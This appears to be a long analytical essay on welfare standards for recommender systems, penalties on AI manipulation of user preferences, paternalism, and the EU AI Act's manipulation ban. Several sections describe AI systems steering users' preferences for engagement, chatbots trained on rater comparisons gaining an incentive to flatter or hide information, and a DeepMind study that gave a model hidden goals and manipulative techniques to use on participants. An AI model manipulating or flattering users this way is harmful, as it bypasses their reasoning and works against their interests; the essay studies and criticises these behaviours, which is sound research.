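Researchers often describe recommender systems as estimating people's preferences and using those estimates to recommend good items. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, point out that this description justifies the systems by their effect on welfare, measured by how well people's preferences are satisfied. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic theories that behavioral research has since contradicted.

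This criticism clearly applies to treating engagement as welfare, but only partly to Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The model explicitly and consistently treats choices as coming from both selves and welfare as depending only on the deliberate one, but it lacks a reason for that restriction.

This problem is more serious for Anwar and colleagues. They say that enrichment can stand for stated preferences, long-term benefits or other things people value for their own sake. But these can conflict, since people sometimes knowingly choose options they expect to make them less happy. A single enrichment score can't represent both what people want and how happy it makes them, so a platform would have to decide which its survey should measure.

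Shirali avoids some conflicts by defining someone who wants calm music at work and the singer's songs in the evening as two types of user, each with fixed interests. This seems right for music, because the situation has changed. It would be less convincing for the video viewer, whose preference changes between planning an evening and spending it. Treating the planner and the watcher as different types would leave open which of them the platform should serve.

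Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, also complain that most recommender systems lack a principled account of welfare, and they offer one for suggesting places to go. They define welfare as the benefit of an activity minus the time and money it takes to get there. One version of their system recommends a place only if the trip is likely enough to leave the user better off, and can otherwise recommend nothing. Accounting for travel corrects a real omission, since a popular restaurant across town may not be worth the drive. But they calculate the benefit from a fixed set of preferences for each person. If someone looks forward to a party all week and wants to stay home when the evening comes, the system's designer still has to decide which preference to use.

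Khosrowi and Beck's criticism therefore matters most when someone uses these models to claim that a platform made people better or worse off. The more modest conclusion, that longer sessions don't prove a benefit, holds under any standard by which a person can watch too much. All these models also take the user's deliberate preferences as given. A feed that gradually changed those preferences could score well when judged by the new ones, which is why some AI researchers have proposed penalizing preference change.

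## Which standard penalties on AI manipulation adopt

A manipulation penalty is a term or constraint in an AI system's objective that discourages unwanted influence on users. To write one, a designer must choose a baseline, which describes the user without the influence, and decide which evaluation of the result counts. It could be the user's evaluation before the influence, after it, or under hypothetical conditions. These choices can commit the designer to a view of the user's interests, even if they only meant to avoid interfering.

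### Comparing users with their earlier and "natural" selves

Some preferences are easier for a recommender system to satisfy than others, because more content suits them or because the people who hold them are more predictable. A system that maximizes engagement over many visits can therefore gain by moving users toward those preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual measures would not reveal this, because a system could replace a user's tastes completely and still score well as long as the user stayed engaged.

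In their model, the user's preferences at time t are a list of numbers, uₜ, and the features of the item the user picks are another list, xₜ. The item's value to the user is uₜ·xₜ, the sum of the products of matching entries. The penalty compares the value of the chosen items under two sets of preferences:

D = Σ E[uₜ·xₜ − sₜ·xₜ]

Here uₜ is what the user has come to prefer with the system, sₜ is what they would have preferred at the baseline, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The penalty is high when the user values the items now but would not have valued them otherwise. The formula doesn't account for why preferences changed, so it penalizes learning to love opera in the same way as getting hooked on outrage.

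Carroll and his co-authors use two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, which they call very crude, because people often change their minds without anything having gone wrong. The second is how preferences would develop "naturally". Ideally, these would be the preferences of a user who knew all the available content, could take it all in, and fully controlled how their tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they substitute one who sees random content.

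This substitution changes the standard. The ideal user resembles the fully informed self in philosophers' accounts of reflective preference, which gives some reason to trust that user's tastes. A user who sees random content is no better informed than anyone else. Carroll and colleagues defend the substitute by arguing that it at least removes the recommender's control over what people see. That makes it a reasonable baseline for judging whether the system influenced someone, but it gives no reason to think the resulting tastes are better. In the researchers' simulation, random content also shifted people's tastes, in the opposite direction from the systems trained for engagement.

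The penalized system maximizes the sum of three terms, with equal weights:

uₜ·xₜ + u₀·xₜ + nₜ·xₜ

These are the values of the chosen item under the user's current preferences, initial preferences (u₀) and natural preferences (nₜ). Subtracting a third of each penalty from engagement gives the same objective as their sum, apart from scale. The penalized objective therefore weighs together three versions of the user's preferences, much as Naik and Reck weigh a person's gains in different frames, and the weights need a similar justification. Carroll and his co-authors present the sum as a way to hedge.

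They tested it on simulated users. They made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a system could benefit from steering people toward those tastes.

| Value of chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted system | Long-term system | Long-term system with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
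| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

(Totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

Without penalties, the long-term system led users to items that had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. With penalties, engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, and the combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05. But the researchers trained the penalized system to maximize that combined score, so the results show that the training worked and how much it reduced engagement. They show that users were better off only if one already accepts that the users' three selves should count equally.

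A real company would also have to estimate users' preferences from their clicks. When the researchers trained systems on a learned model of the users, the penalized system still scored far higher than the unpenalized one (15.52 against 3.36). The learned model ranked the two systems correctly, but it put the unpenalized system's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, and so greatly understated the harm by the researchers' own measure.

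### Removing the reason to change users

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a method for designers who want to avoid deciding which preferences users ought to have. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to damage it on purpose. A person's political beliefs may be an example, because there might be no proper ranking of them, or it might be wrong for a company to write one down. They therefore want a system to have no reason to influence such beliefs, even in the "right" direction.

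The method scores each action by the reward it would bring if it had no effect on the delicate part:

score of a = U(a, Z(ā))

Here a is the action under consideration, ā is a default action, and Z(ā) is how the user's preferences would develop after the default. The system gets credit for all the effects of a except those that come from changing the user's preferences.

Their example is a robot on an errand for ice cream. The long way round earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts before the robot arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into a river and gets the 10. Under the new objective, the robot calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way.

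The example also shows why the method sets no welfare standard. The robot doesn't push anyone in, but it would also have no incentive to pull anyone out, because its objective doesn't count any effect it has on where the person is. A recommender trained this way would have no incentive to worsen a user's compulsive habit or to help the user overcome it.

Such a system can still change people as a side effect. Farquhar and his co-authors suggest a case in which the content that most interests someone, given their current views, also happens to radicalize them. The system would recommend that content because it suits the person now, and would radicalize them as a result. The method is safe only if unintended effects of this kind are unlikely to be bad, which Farquhar and his co-authors say is hard to prove.

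They tested the method in a simulation where people become more interested in whatever they see. It slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some change. The researchers could check the result for the robot against a score that penalized pushing people into rivers, but they had no such score for the recommender because they did not know which changes in users' preferences would be desirable.

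The method still adopts one standard, which is to treat engagement as the value of the content. The recommender is rewarded for clicks, which it predicts from the user's baseline preferences. The method also might not affect autoplay. If autoplay keeps someone watching only because stopping takes effort, their tastes stay the same and the extra viewing still counts as a success.

### Eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts

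Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should aim at if it already knows how a person would evaluate everything at every stage. They write θ for the person's state of mind, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, and R_θ(a) for how the person evaluates action a in that state. The system's actions can change θ. The objective is then usually a sum over time,

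Σ R_θ(aₜ),

and the designer has to decide which θ to use at each step.

In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and leaving him alone returns him to his original views. Each version of Bob has an opinion about both actions:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
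| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his original views and the system acts three times. If each step is scored by the views Bob holds at that step, showing him conspiracy theories every time totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone totals 30, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. It does the same if all three steps are scored by his final views, because the totals are then 300 and 30. If they are all scored by his original views, the totals are −300 and 30, so the system leaves him alone.

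The next table covers all eight objectives. The third column gives the nearest of the five standards for each, though the match is often loose.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Nearest welfare standard | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Subjective well-being, if the evaluations record feelings | Conspiracy theories |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Reflective preference, without protection against influence | Conspiracy theories |
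| Initial reward | The person at the start | Debiased preference, if later changes count as mistakes | Left alone |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each moment without the system | Debiased preference, if the system's influence counts as the mistake | Left alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Subjective well-being, with a ban on influence | Left alone |
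| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Subjective well-being, for the present moment | Left alone |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designer selects | Debiased or reflective preference | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | P*, with a presumption in favor of inaction | Left alone |

Privileged reward includes attempts to correct for cognitive biases as well as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. None of the eight adopts the opportunity criterion, because they all score what happens to the person rather than what the person could still choose.

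Real-time reward and final reward, the two objectives that make Bob a conspiracy theorist, resemble common ways of training AI systems. Recommender systems trained for long-term engagement count each click when it happens, which resembles real-time reward. Developers often train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers, which resembles final reward and creates an incentive to win the rater over by flattery or by hiding information. Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches rest on simplifying assumptions. Chatbot training also resembles myopic reward if each answer is treated as a single step.

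Maximizing real-time reward can even override a preference that all of a person's selves share. In another of their examples, both of the person's possible selves would rather the system did nothing, but the influenced self gives higher numbers to everything, so the system influences the person in order to collect those higher numbers. The numbers represent how people evaluate the system's actions, and the two selves may not use them in the same way. If they instead measured feelings on a single scale, someone who judges welfare by feelings could accept the result. P* would rank doing nothing higher because both selves prefer it, whatever the size of the numbers.

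The objectives that leave Bob alone also have problems. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that uses initial reward keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he stops believing them, it changes his mind back. Initial reward can also push people away from their starting point. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has always wanted to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him working as one, however unhappy he is.

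Designers can also change how far ahead a system plans. If the system in Bob's case looks only two steps ahead, real-time reward gives 0 for the conspiracy theories and 20 for leaving him alone, so it doesn't influence him. But a short-sighted system has a stronger incentive to use clickbait, which attracts attention at once but reduces trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. Longer planning, however, can reward a system for building up a habit in users. It isn't always obvious how far ahead a system plans. A system that picks each video by the predicted length of the whole session can end up acting as if it planned ahead if its developers repeatedly retrain it on the results. The planning period affects which kinds of influence increase a system's reward, but doesn't determine which are bad for people.

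### The same numbers, a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can prompt her to work out, but she doesn't want it to. Once she has energy, she is glad of the prompts and wants them to continue even when she is tired. Carroll and his co-authors give her case the same numbers as Bob's, with the tired Diana in place of the original Bob and the energetic Diana in place of the conspiracy theorist.

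Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and would at least consider letting it prompt Diana. No formula that uses only the numbers can do both. This problem goes beyond Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about behavior, because here even knowing what each self wants doesn't settle which self should count. The designer has to supply a reason from outside the model, for instance by appealing to debiased preference and arguing that Bob's new views rest on false beliefs and Diana's don't.

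### Giving every possible self a veto

The last of the eight objectives tries to avoid this choice. Carroll and his co-authors call a plan unambiguously desirable if, for every state of mind θ the person could reach,

expected total by R_θ under the plan ≥ expected total by R_θ under inaction.

ParetoUD also rules out a plan if another permitted plan is better according to one self and at least as good according to all the others. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew had proposed a similar test for nudges, under which people should approve of a nudge both before and after they are nudged.

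The rule works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career Taylor ended up in, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. P* would give much the same answer if Taylor's choices matched these evaluations, because it would rank both careers above staying stuck and neither above the other.

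The two approaches differ when selves disagree. Bob's original self gives three steps of inaction a total of 30, and even one step of conspiracy theories would reduce this to −80, so the rule permits only inaction. But Bob the conspiracy theorist gives inaction −300 and constant conspiracy theories 300, so a unanimity test like P* ranks neither above the other. Permitting only inaction can be a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that influence would harm Bob, and the same precaution leaves Diana on the couch.

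The result also depends on what counts as inaction. If the app starts without autoplay, the rule forbids introducing it, because the viewer ranks 60 minutes above 90 both when planning and when autoplay is off. If the app already has autoplay and the company calls keeping it "inaction", the rule forbids removing it, because the viewer ranks 90 minutes above 60 when autoplay is on. Carroll and his co-authors mean inaction to stand for the system not existing, which would prevent the company from counting existing autoplay as inaction. But in their clickbait example they treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and they concede that this is somewhat arbitrary.

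The rule forbids an influence if the person would object to it in any state of mind the system could produce, including those it could produce only by manipulation. If a system could also turn Taylor into someone who loved being stuck, the rule would no longer allow it to encourage either career. P* has the same problem when an analyst admits more frames. A designer could exclude some selves, as an analyst can exclude frames, but would then have to make the judgment that the rule was meant to avoid.

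### Limits on how far preferences may move

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this rule would probably often recommend inaction in practice. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and propose limiting it. Let Δₜ be the distance between a person's average preferences at time t with the system and with a baseline policy. The system must satisfy two conditions:

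Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every t.

B limits total influence. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, though as written it limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any one time. They let the baseline vary with the setting, so for an educational system it might be what a human tutor would have done.

These limits measure how far someone is steered but not in which direction, so steering them toward a healthier life uses as much of the budget as steering them the same distance toward a worse one. The sum also counts a change at every step it lasts. Suppose a good lesson raises someone's interest in music by 1 point on a 10-point scale for 20 steps. It uses 20 units, while a misleading campaign that raises their desire for a product by 2 points for three steps uses only 6. With a budget of 10 and δ = 2, the limits allow the campaign but not the lesson.

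Δₜ can also miss influence because it uses an average. If the baseline is 5 and a system is equally likely to move someone from 5 to 2 or from 5 to 8, their average preference is still 5, so Δₜ is zero. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome before averaging would fix this problem, but the measure would still ignore the direction of the change.

Besides these limits, Kanwal and Tran require that the person not be too dissatisfied with the result in retrospect, which resembles reflective preference, and that the system not worsen the person's factual errors, which overlaps with debiased preference. When the system is uncertain about what the person wants, it should keep more of their options open. This is close to the opportunity criterion, which the eight earlier objectives leave out. The retrospective requirement has the same weakness as final reward, since the system may have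 shaped the later self who judges the result. The limit on influence helps by restricting how much of that approval the system can manufacture.

Kanwal and Tran propose that the system should ultimately improve the person's "true experienced well-being", which includes objective aspects of a good life as well as satisfied preferences. A loss would be a fall in this well-being. But nobody can observe it directly, and they leave open how to estimate it. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect something like addiction, because staying close to the baseline could itself harm the person.

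### What tests of manipulation measure

Researchers can also test a finished model on people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind did this with Gemini 3 Pro. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They think every case of manipulation involves process harm, which is the disrespect for the person's reasoning. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against the person's own interests.

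They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which argued for one side. A control group read information cards that also favored one side. Finally, participants rated their view again and decided whether to make two commitments, one in principle and one involving money.

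The researchers gave some versions of the model a hidden goal and told them to use particular manipulative techniques. They gave others the same kind of goal but told them not to deceive anyone or invent information. The model could manipulate when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behavior in the experiments. The results varied between topics and countries, and the number of manipulative techniques the model used did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behavior changed.

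Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm by how often the model uses manipulative techniques. This is a standard for how to treat people, like Lyons and Sugden's rules against deception, and a model can violate it without making anyone worse off. They measure outcome harm by how much more people's beliefs or behavior change than in the control group. They define such a change as harmful only if it is against the person's interests, but the measure counts every change. If a conversation raises someone's willingness to make an investment from 40 to 60, the result is the same whether or not the investment suits them. They call the measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can also include the effects of honest persuasion.

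They have good reason not to measure actual loss, since seriously harming participants would be unethical. They also want to catch manipulation before a model's release, when its behavior is easier to observe than its long-term effects. But they note that the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A high score on either measure would therefore be a reason to investigate a model, but would not show that it met this condition.

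Researchers could measure loss more directly even with small stakes. After a conversation about an investment, they could give participants accurate, balanced information and let them withdraw their money. The difference between the share who withdrew and the same share in the control group would measure loss by the reflective standard. Or researchers could have the model argue for an option that is certain to pay less than another and count the money participants gave up, as Bernheim and his colleagues did with riskless choices. If someone knowingly accepted a lower return to support a company they admired and stood by the decision afterward, only the second measure would record a loss.

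## Whether any standard avoids paternalism

Suppose a chatbot persuades someone to make an investment, and they keep it even after getting balanced information. A researcher who still counts the investment as a loss disagrees with the person about their interests. Paternalism means replacing a person's own judgment about their good with someone else's in order to benefit them, so acting on the researcher's judgment for that reason would be paternalistic. Avoiding paternalism doesn't guarantee treating people well. For example, a company that uses autoplay to sell more advertising may defeat its users' plans, but it isn't being paternalistic, because it isn't trying to help them.

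### Choices, means and ends

Overruling a choice means stopping a person from making it or from getting what they chose. Correcting someone's means is helping them get what they already want, while correcting their ends is deciding that they should want something else. A person can make either correction with or without overruling a choice.

Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, gives an easy case and a hard one. In the easy case, Gertrude in *Hamlet* drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. Someone who snatched the cup would overrule her choice but correct only her means, since she wanted to drink wine, not to die. Telling her about the poison would correct the same error and leave the choice to her.

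The hard case is Hausman's friend Mary, a borderline diabetic who eats two helpings of chocolate mousse at a party and regrets it the next day. She knew what was in the mousse and what it could do to her. Anyone who calls her choice a mistake has to judge her ends, by saying that her health should have counted for more than her pleasure.

Even in Gertrude's case, we have to assume what her ends are. Hausman notes that she might know about the poison and drink the wine to protect Hamlet. If so, taking the cup from her would defeat her most important aim.

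### Rules that restrain the influencer

A rule against lying to shoppers restricts sellers and takes nothing from shoppers that they are likely to want. It protects their judgment instead of replacing it. A ban on autoplay, however, takes the feature away from some viewers who like it and understand what it does. If the government bans autoplay for those viewers' own good, the ban is paternalistic toward them, even though it applies only to companies.

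The government may instead intend the same ban to protect viewers who have asked for help to stop watching. Viewers who like autoplay would then lose something, but nobody would have claimed to know their interests better than they do. To tell whether a rule is paternalistic toward someone, we can ask whether it would still apply, for their own good, if they understood the practice and asked for it.

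People sometimes ask to be influenced. Suppose a smoker tells an AI coach on Monday to shame them whenever they mention buying cigarettes, and to ignore any later request to stop. On Friday they tell it to stop. If the coach stops, Monday's request has no effect at the moment it was meant for. If the coach continues, it overrules Friday's request. A law against such coaches would overrule Monday's request too. Whoever designs the coach or writes the law has to decide which request counts.

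A delay can reduce this conflict. In the phone experiment, changes to a time limit took effect the next day, so the earlier decision held for a few hours but the person could still reverse it. This seems a reasonable model for influence that people request, at least when they know what the method will be like. Consent to deception is weaker because nobody can know in advance which falsehoods they are agreeing to. A request also counts for less if the system's earlier influence produced it, as when an AI companion has led a user to ask it to make leaving harder.

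### Where each standard needs an outside judgment

All five standards leave something for an analyst to decide.

| Standard | What the analyst decides | How this affects the video viewer |
|---|---|---|
| P* | Which frames to admit | 60 minutes ranks above 90 only if the autoplay frame is excluded |
| Debiased preference | Which influences on a choice are mistakes | Autoplay's harm is larger if tonight's extra weight on pleasure is an error |
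| Reflective preference | When and how the person reconsiders | The viewer may favor 30 minutes the evening before and 60 once the videos start |
| Subjective well-being | Which reports to use and how to add them up | 90 minutes looks best if nobody asks about the next day |
| Opportunity criterion | Which options are different, and which are really open | A hidden off switch may or may not leave stopping available |

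These decisions aren't equally intrusive. If the analyst admits every frame, P* overrules no choice, but then it doesn't rank this viewer's options. Debiased preference intrudes little when the mistake is about a fact, such as the time, and much more when it is about how to weigh pleasure against tiredness. The reflective standard lets the person reach the conclusion, though someone else arranges the conditions. Subjective well-being can depart furthest from people's own judgments, because the option it ranks highest may be one that a person would refuse in every frame and after any amount of thought. Sugden's opportunity criterion requires no judgment about what is good for the viewer, but it still overrides people who would rather have fewer options.

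A better formula can't remove the need for such decisions. When choices change with the frame, an analyst can't hold both that one ranking is right in every frame and that each choice is right in the frame where the person made it. Combining the frames runs into a theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved about voting, with frames in place of voters. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a single complete and transitive ranking while meeting these conditions:

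- If all frames rank x above y, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined ranking of x and y depends only on how the frames rank those two.
- No single frame always decides.

Majority voting among the viewer's three frames gives a consistent ranking in this case, with 60 minutes above 90 and 90 above 30. But if the viewer ranked 30 above 60 when autoplay was on, with 90 still first, the vote would produce a cycle, with 30 above 60, 60 above 90, and 90 above 30. P* avoids cycles by leaving options unranked. The long-run criterion for present bias avoids them by always letting the planner decide. Naik and Reck's weights depend on the size of each gain as well as the rankings, so the analyst has to decide how to compare gains across frames.

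*The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics* (Kolmar, 2026) makes the more radical argument that any version of the theory definite enough to rank options contains claims about what is good for people, whatever their own attitudes. Economists who infer welfare from choices usually say that they take no position on what people ought to value, but Kolmar argues that behavior leaves open several things they must settle before ranking anything. One is how to divide up the options. If 90 minutes with autoplay and 90 minutes without it are different options, the viewer's choices may not conflict at all. Economists must also settle which rule people use when choosing and how satisfying a preference relates to what people experience, and people may never have experienced some of the options.

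The table supports the argument against neutrality, but the further conclusion is less secure. An analyst who excludes the autoplay frame is making an outside judgment about which of the viewer's judgments to trust. An analyst who called 60 minutes better even though the viewer preferred 90 in every frame would go further, claiming that 60 minutes is better for the viewer whatever the viewer thinks. Both analysts should give the viewer a reason, but the second has more to justify.

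### Judging choices by ordinary prudence

If outside judgments are unavoidable, an analyst could state them openly. Hausman once denied that Thaler and Sunstein's view requires an inner rational agent. By 2022 he agreed with Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden that it does, and proposed a way to justify nudges without one.

A nudge, such as a pension default, may create the preference by which people later judge it. In that case, an employer can't use the standard "as judged by themselves" to decide which default is better. Sunstein has replied that people's own judgments are good, if imperfect, evidence of whether a nudge improves their welfare. Hausman accepts this but points out that if those judgments are only evidence of welfare, welfare must be something other than the judgments.

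Hausman proposes relying instead on generalizations about what is usually good for people. To justify putting fruit at the front, a cafeteria manager needs only three generalizations: fruit is healthier than mousse, being healthier is good, and mousse has no other generally important benefit. The manager doesn't need to know what any particular customer truly prefers. Mary's second helping was a mistake because it was likely to harm her, judging by what harms most people like her.

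Such generalizations have exceptions, so Hausman thinks they can justify nudges but are a questionable basis for coercion. With a nudge, someone who wants the mousse can still take it. Hausman also assumes that whoever arranges the cafeteria has the authority to promote benefits that almost nobody disputes, and acknowledges that this assumption is open to challenge.

Ordinary prudence helps with a problem in designing AI systems. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and could prompt Diana to exercise. Both cases have the same numbers, so no formula based on those numbers can treat them differently. Prudence distinguishes them because exercise is good for most people and believing falsehoods usually isn't. But it gives little guidance on which political party someone should support or whether they should become a poet. The third generalization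 about mousse is also doubtful, since pleasure is a benefit too. For the video viewer, prudence clearly favors getting enough sleep, but it doesn't determine how much sleep an enjoyable half hour is worth.

### When to ban, nudge or leave alone

Even if we agree on what counts as a mistake, it doesn't follow that anyone should intervene. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, divides opinion into three camps. Coercive paternalists think evidence of human error greatly strengthens the case for mandates and bans. They reject John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, under which society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. Libertarian paternalists favor nudges such as warnings, labels and automatic enrollment, which leave people free to choose. Antipaternalists would at most "boost" people's ability to choose well.

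Each camp is right under some conditions. Suppose 100 people buy a product. Those who buy it by mistake lose $10 each, and those who really want it gain $10 each. A ban stops everyone, while a nudge stops half of the mistaken buyers and a tenth of the rest. The table shows each policy's total gain compared with doing nothing.

| Buyers who are mistaken | Ban | Nudge | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
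| 90 | +$800 | +$440 | Ban |
| 50 | $0 | +$200 | Nudge |
| 0 | −$1,000 | −$100 | Do nothing |

These invented numbers match Sunstein's conclusions. The case for coercion is strongest when all or most people err, because a nudge would leave many of them making the same mistake. Nudges often do better when people differ, since those with good reasons to ignore them can do so. When people differ but are well informed and unbiased, antipaternalism makes sense. In an earlier version, *Coercive Paternalism vs. Libertarian Paternalism vs. Antipaternalism* (2025), Sunstein held that nudges often have the advantage if we care about autonomy as well.

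But someone has to count mistakes to fill in the first column, and the count depends on the welfare standard. The antipaternalists' best argument is based on this dependence. Sugden, Rizzo and Whitman deny that inconsistency is evidence of error, so they would often count far fewer mistakes. A planner may also mistake a difference in taste for an error, and there is experimental evidence that people do this when they choose for others.

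### What people impose on one another

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, had 303 participants in Cologne decide which options another person could choose from. Each option combined a payment that day with another six months later. One menu offered €0 now and €15 later, €2 now and €12 later, or €4 now and €2 later. Participants could remove up to two of the three options, and these decisions did not affect their own pay.

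The researchers ruled out some innocent reasons for removing an option. Participants could send advice or mark an option as a bad idea, so they didn't need to remove one to express an opinion. The other person ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing one couldn't spare them effort or temptation.

On average, participants removed the least patient option 33 percent of the time, the middle one 12 percent and the most patient one 5 percent. About 38 percent of participants never removed anything. When participants did restrict the choice, they said the smaller set was better for the other person 65 percent of the time and worse 26 percent of the time. Most restrictions were therefore paternalistic in the full sense, since the people who imposed them thought they were helping.

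Participants who restricted others' choices seem to have disapproved of impatience itself rather than trying to correct present bias. To separate these motives, Ambuehl and his co-authors delayed every payment in some menus by a week. With nothing available immediately, β reduces both payments equally, so there is no mistake to correct under the long-run criterion. Participants took less money early for themselves when the payments were delayed, and they expected others to do the same, but they restricted others at least as much as before.

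Participants gave some weight to the other person's views. On average, they allowed people who described themselves as impatient and often regretful 31 cents less in early money than people who were impatient and happy about it. In another condition, the second payment was in a currency, and the researchers set how much it was worth to the other person, so there was no preference to disapprove of. Restrictions that participants described as helpful then fell from 26 to 12 percent of rounds.

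Participants who chose patiently for themselves imposed more patience on others. This is the opposite of what would have happened if participants had removed the options they had trouble resisting themselves. Participants also wrongly expected others to choose as they did, so patient and impatient participants expected their restrictions to make a difference about equally often. Similarly, lighter drinkers were more likely to support a higher alcohol tax in another jurisdiction.

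The sums were small, and the participants weren't regulators, who have to give reasons and can consult evidence. Removing an option that gives up €9 of a possible €15 is also hard to fault, although a person short of cash might want that option. Still, the experiment is a good reason to distrust the feeling that someone else's choice is obviously a mistake. A designer who decides which version of a user an AI system should serve could easily choose the version most like the designer.

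### The manipulation ban in the EU's AI Act

Legislators have to act without agreement on a standard. The European Union's AI Act does so by combining two conditions. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the conditions are cumulative, so the ban requires both a distorted decision and actual or likely harm.

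This is still the law. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes that a July 2026 regulation made to the Act and shows none to the manipulation ban. The regulation added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The new bans apply from December 2, 2026, and the official guidelines of February 2025 do not cover them, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

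The condition about decisions is closest to debiased preference, because it compares what the person decided with what they would have decided if the technique had not impaired their judgment. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed that an informed decision requires accurate information, comprehension, freedom from manipulation and an understanding of the AI's influence. Like Lyons and Sugden's rules, this condition concerns how a firm treats people.

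The condition about harm depends on a view of what is bad for people. The Act's recitals, which explain its purposes, mention serious damage to health, including psychological health, and to financial interests. This view is much closer to Hausman's generalizations than to any of the five standards, because almost everyone wants to avoid such damage. The harm may also fall on someone other than the person manipulated, and preventing that isn't paternalism.

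The ban applies only when both conditions are met, so each limits the interventions the other could justify. If an AI salesperson invents a deadline and this persuades someone to join a pension plan that suits them well, the decision is distorted but there is no significant harm. If an honest system helps a well-informed gambler find a casino and the gambler loses their savings, the harm is serious, but nothing impaired the decision, so the ban doesn't let a regulator overrule it. A chatbot that poses as a financial adviser and talks someone into a worthless investment could meet both conditions.

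Because of this caution, the ban leaves out many lesser harms. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading, partly because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Like tests for mistakes, this approach treats a false alarm as worse than a miss. Other laws still apply, so consumer protection law might prohibit the salesperson's false deadline. The manipulation ban probably wouldn't help the video viewer who watches the clock and keeps watching, since autoplay leaves them able to make an informed decision and an extra half hour is unlikely to count as significant harm.

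A second ban in the same article is more protective. It covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It requires distorted behavior and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. It could therefore apply to a vulnerable person who understood what they were doing, which makes it more likely to be paternalistic.

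The manipulation ban has no general exception for people who ask to be influenced, whereas the new ban on sexual images depends on consent. The smoker's AI coach is probably legal anyway, because helping someone quit does no significant harm. Under Recital 29, the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment with the patient's explicit consent. A coach that shamed someone into dangerous fasting at their own request would be a harder case. The request might show that they made an informed decision at the start, but not that they could still make one after weeks of pressure.

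Franklin and colleagues found another gap in a 2023 draft, which covered distorting people's behavior but not their preferences. A system could change what someone wants now and affect their decisions only much later, when nothing seemed to be impairing their judgment. The researchers proposed adding preferences to the ban, but the final text still refers only to behavior.
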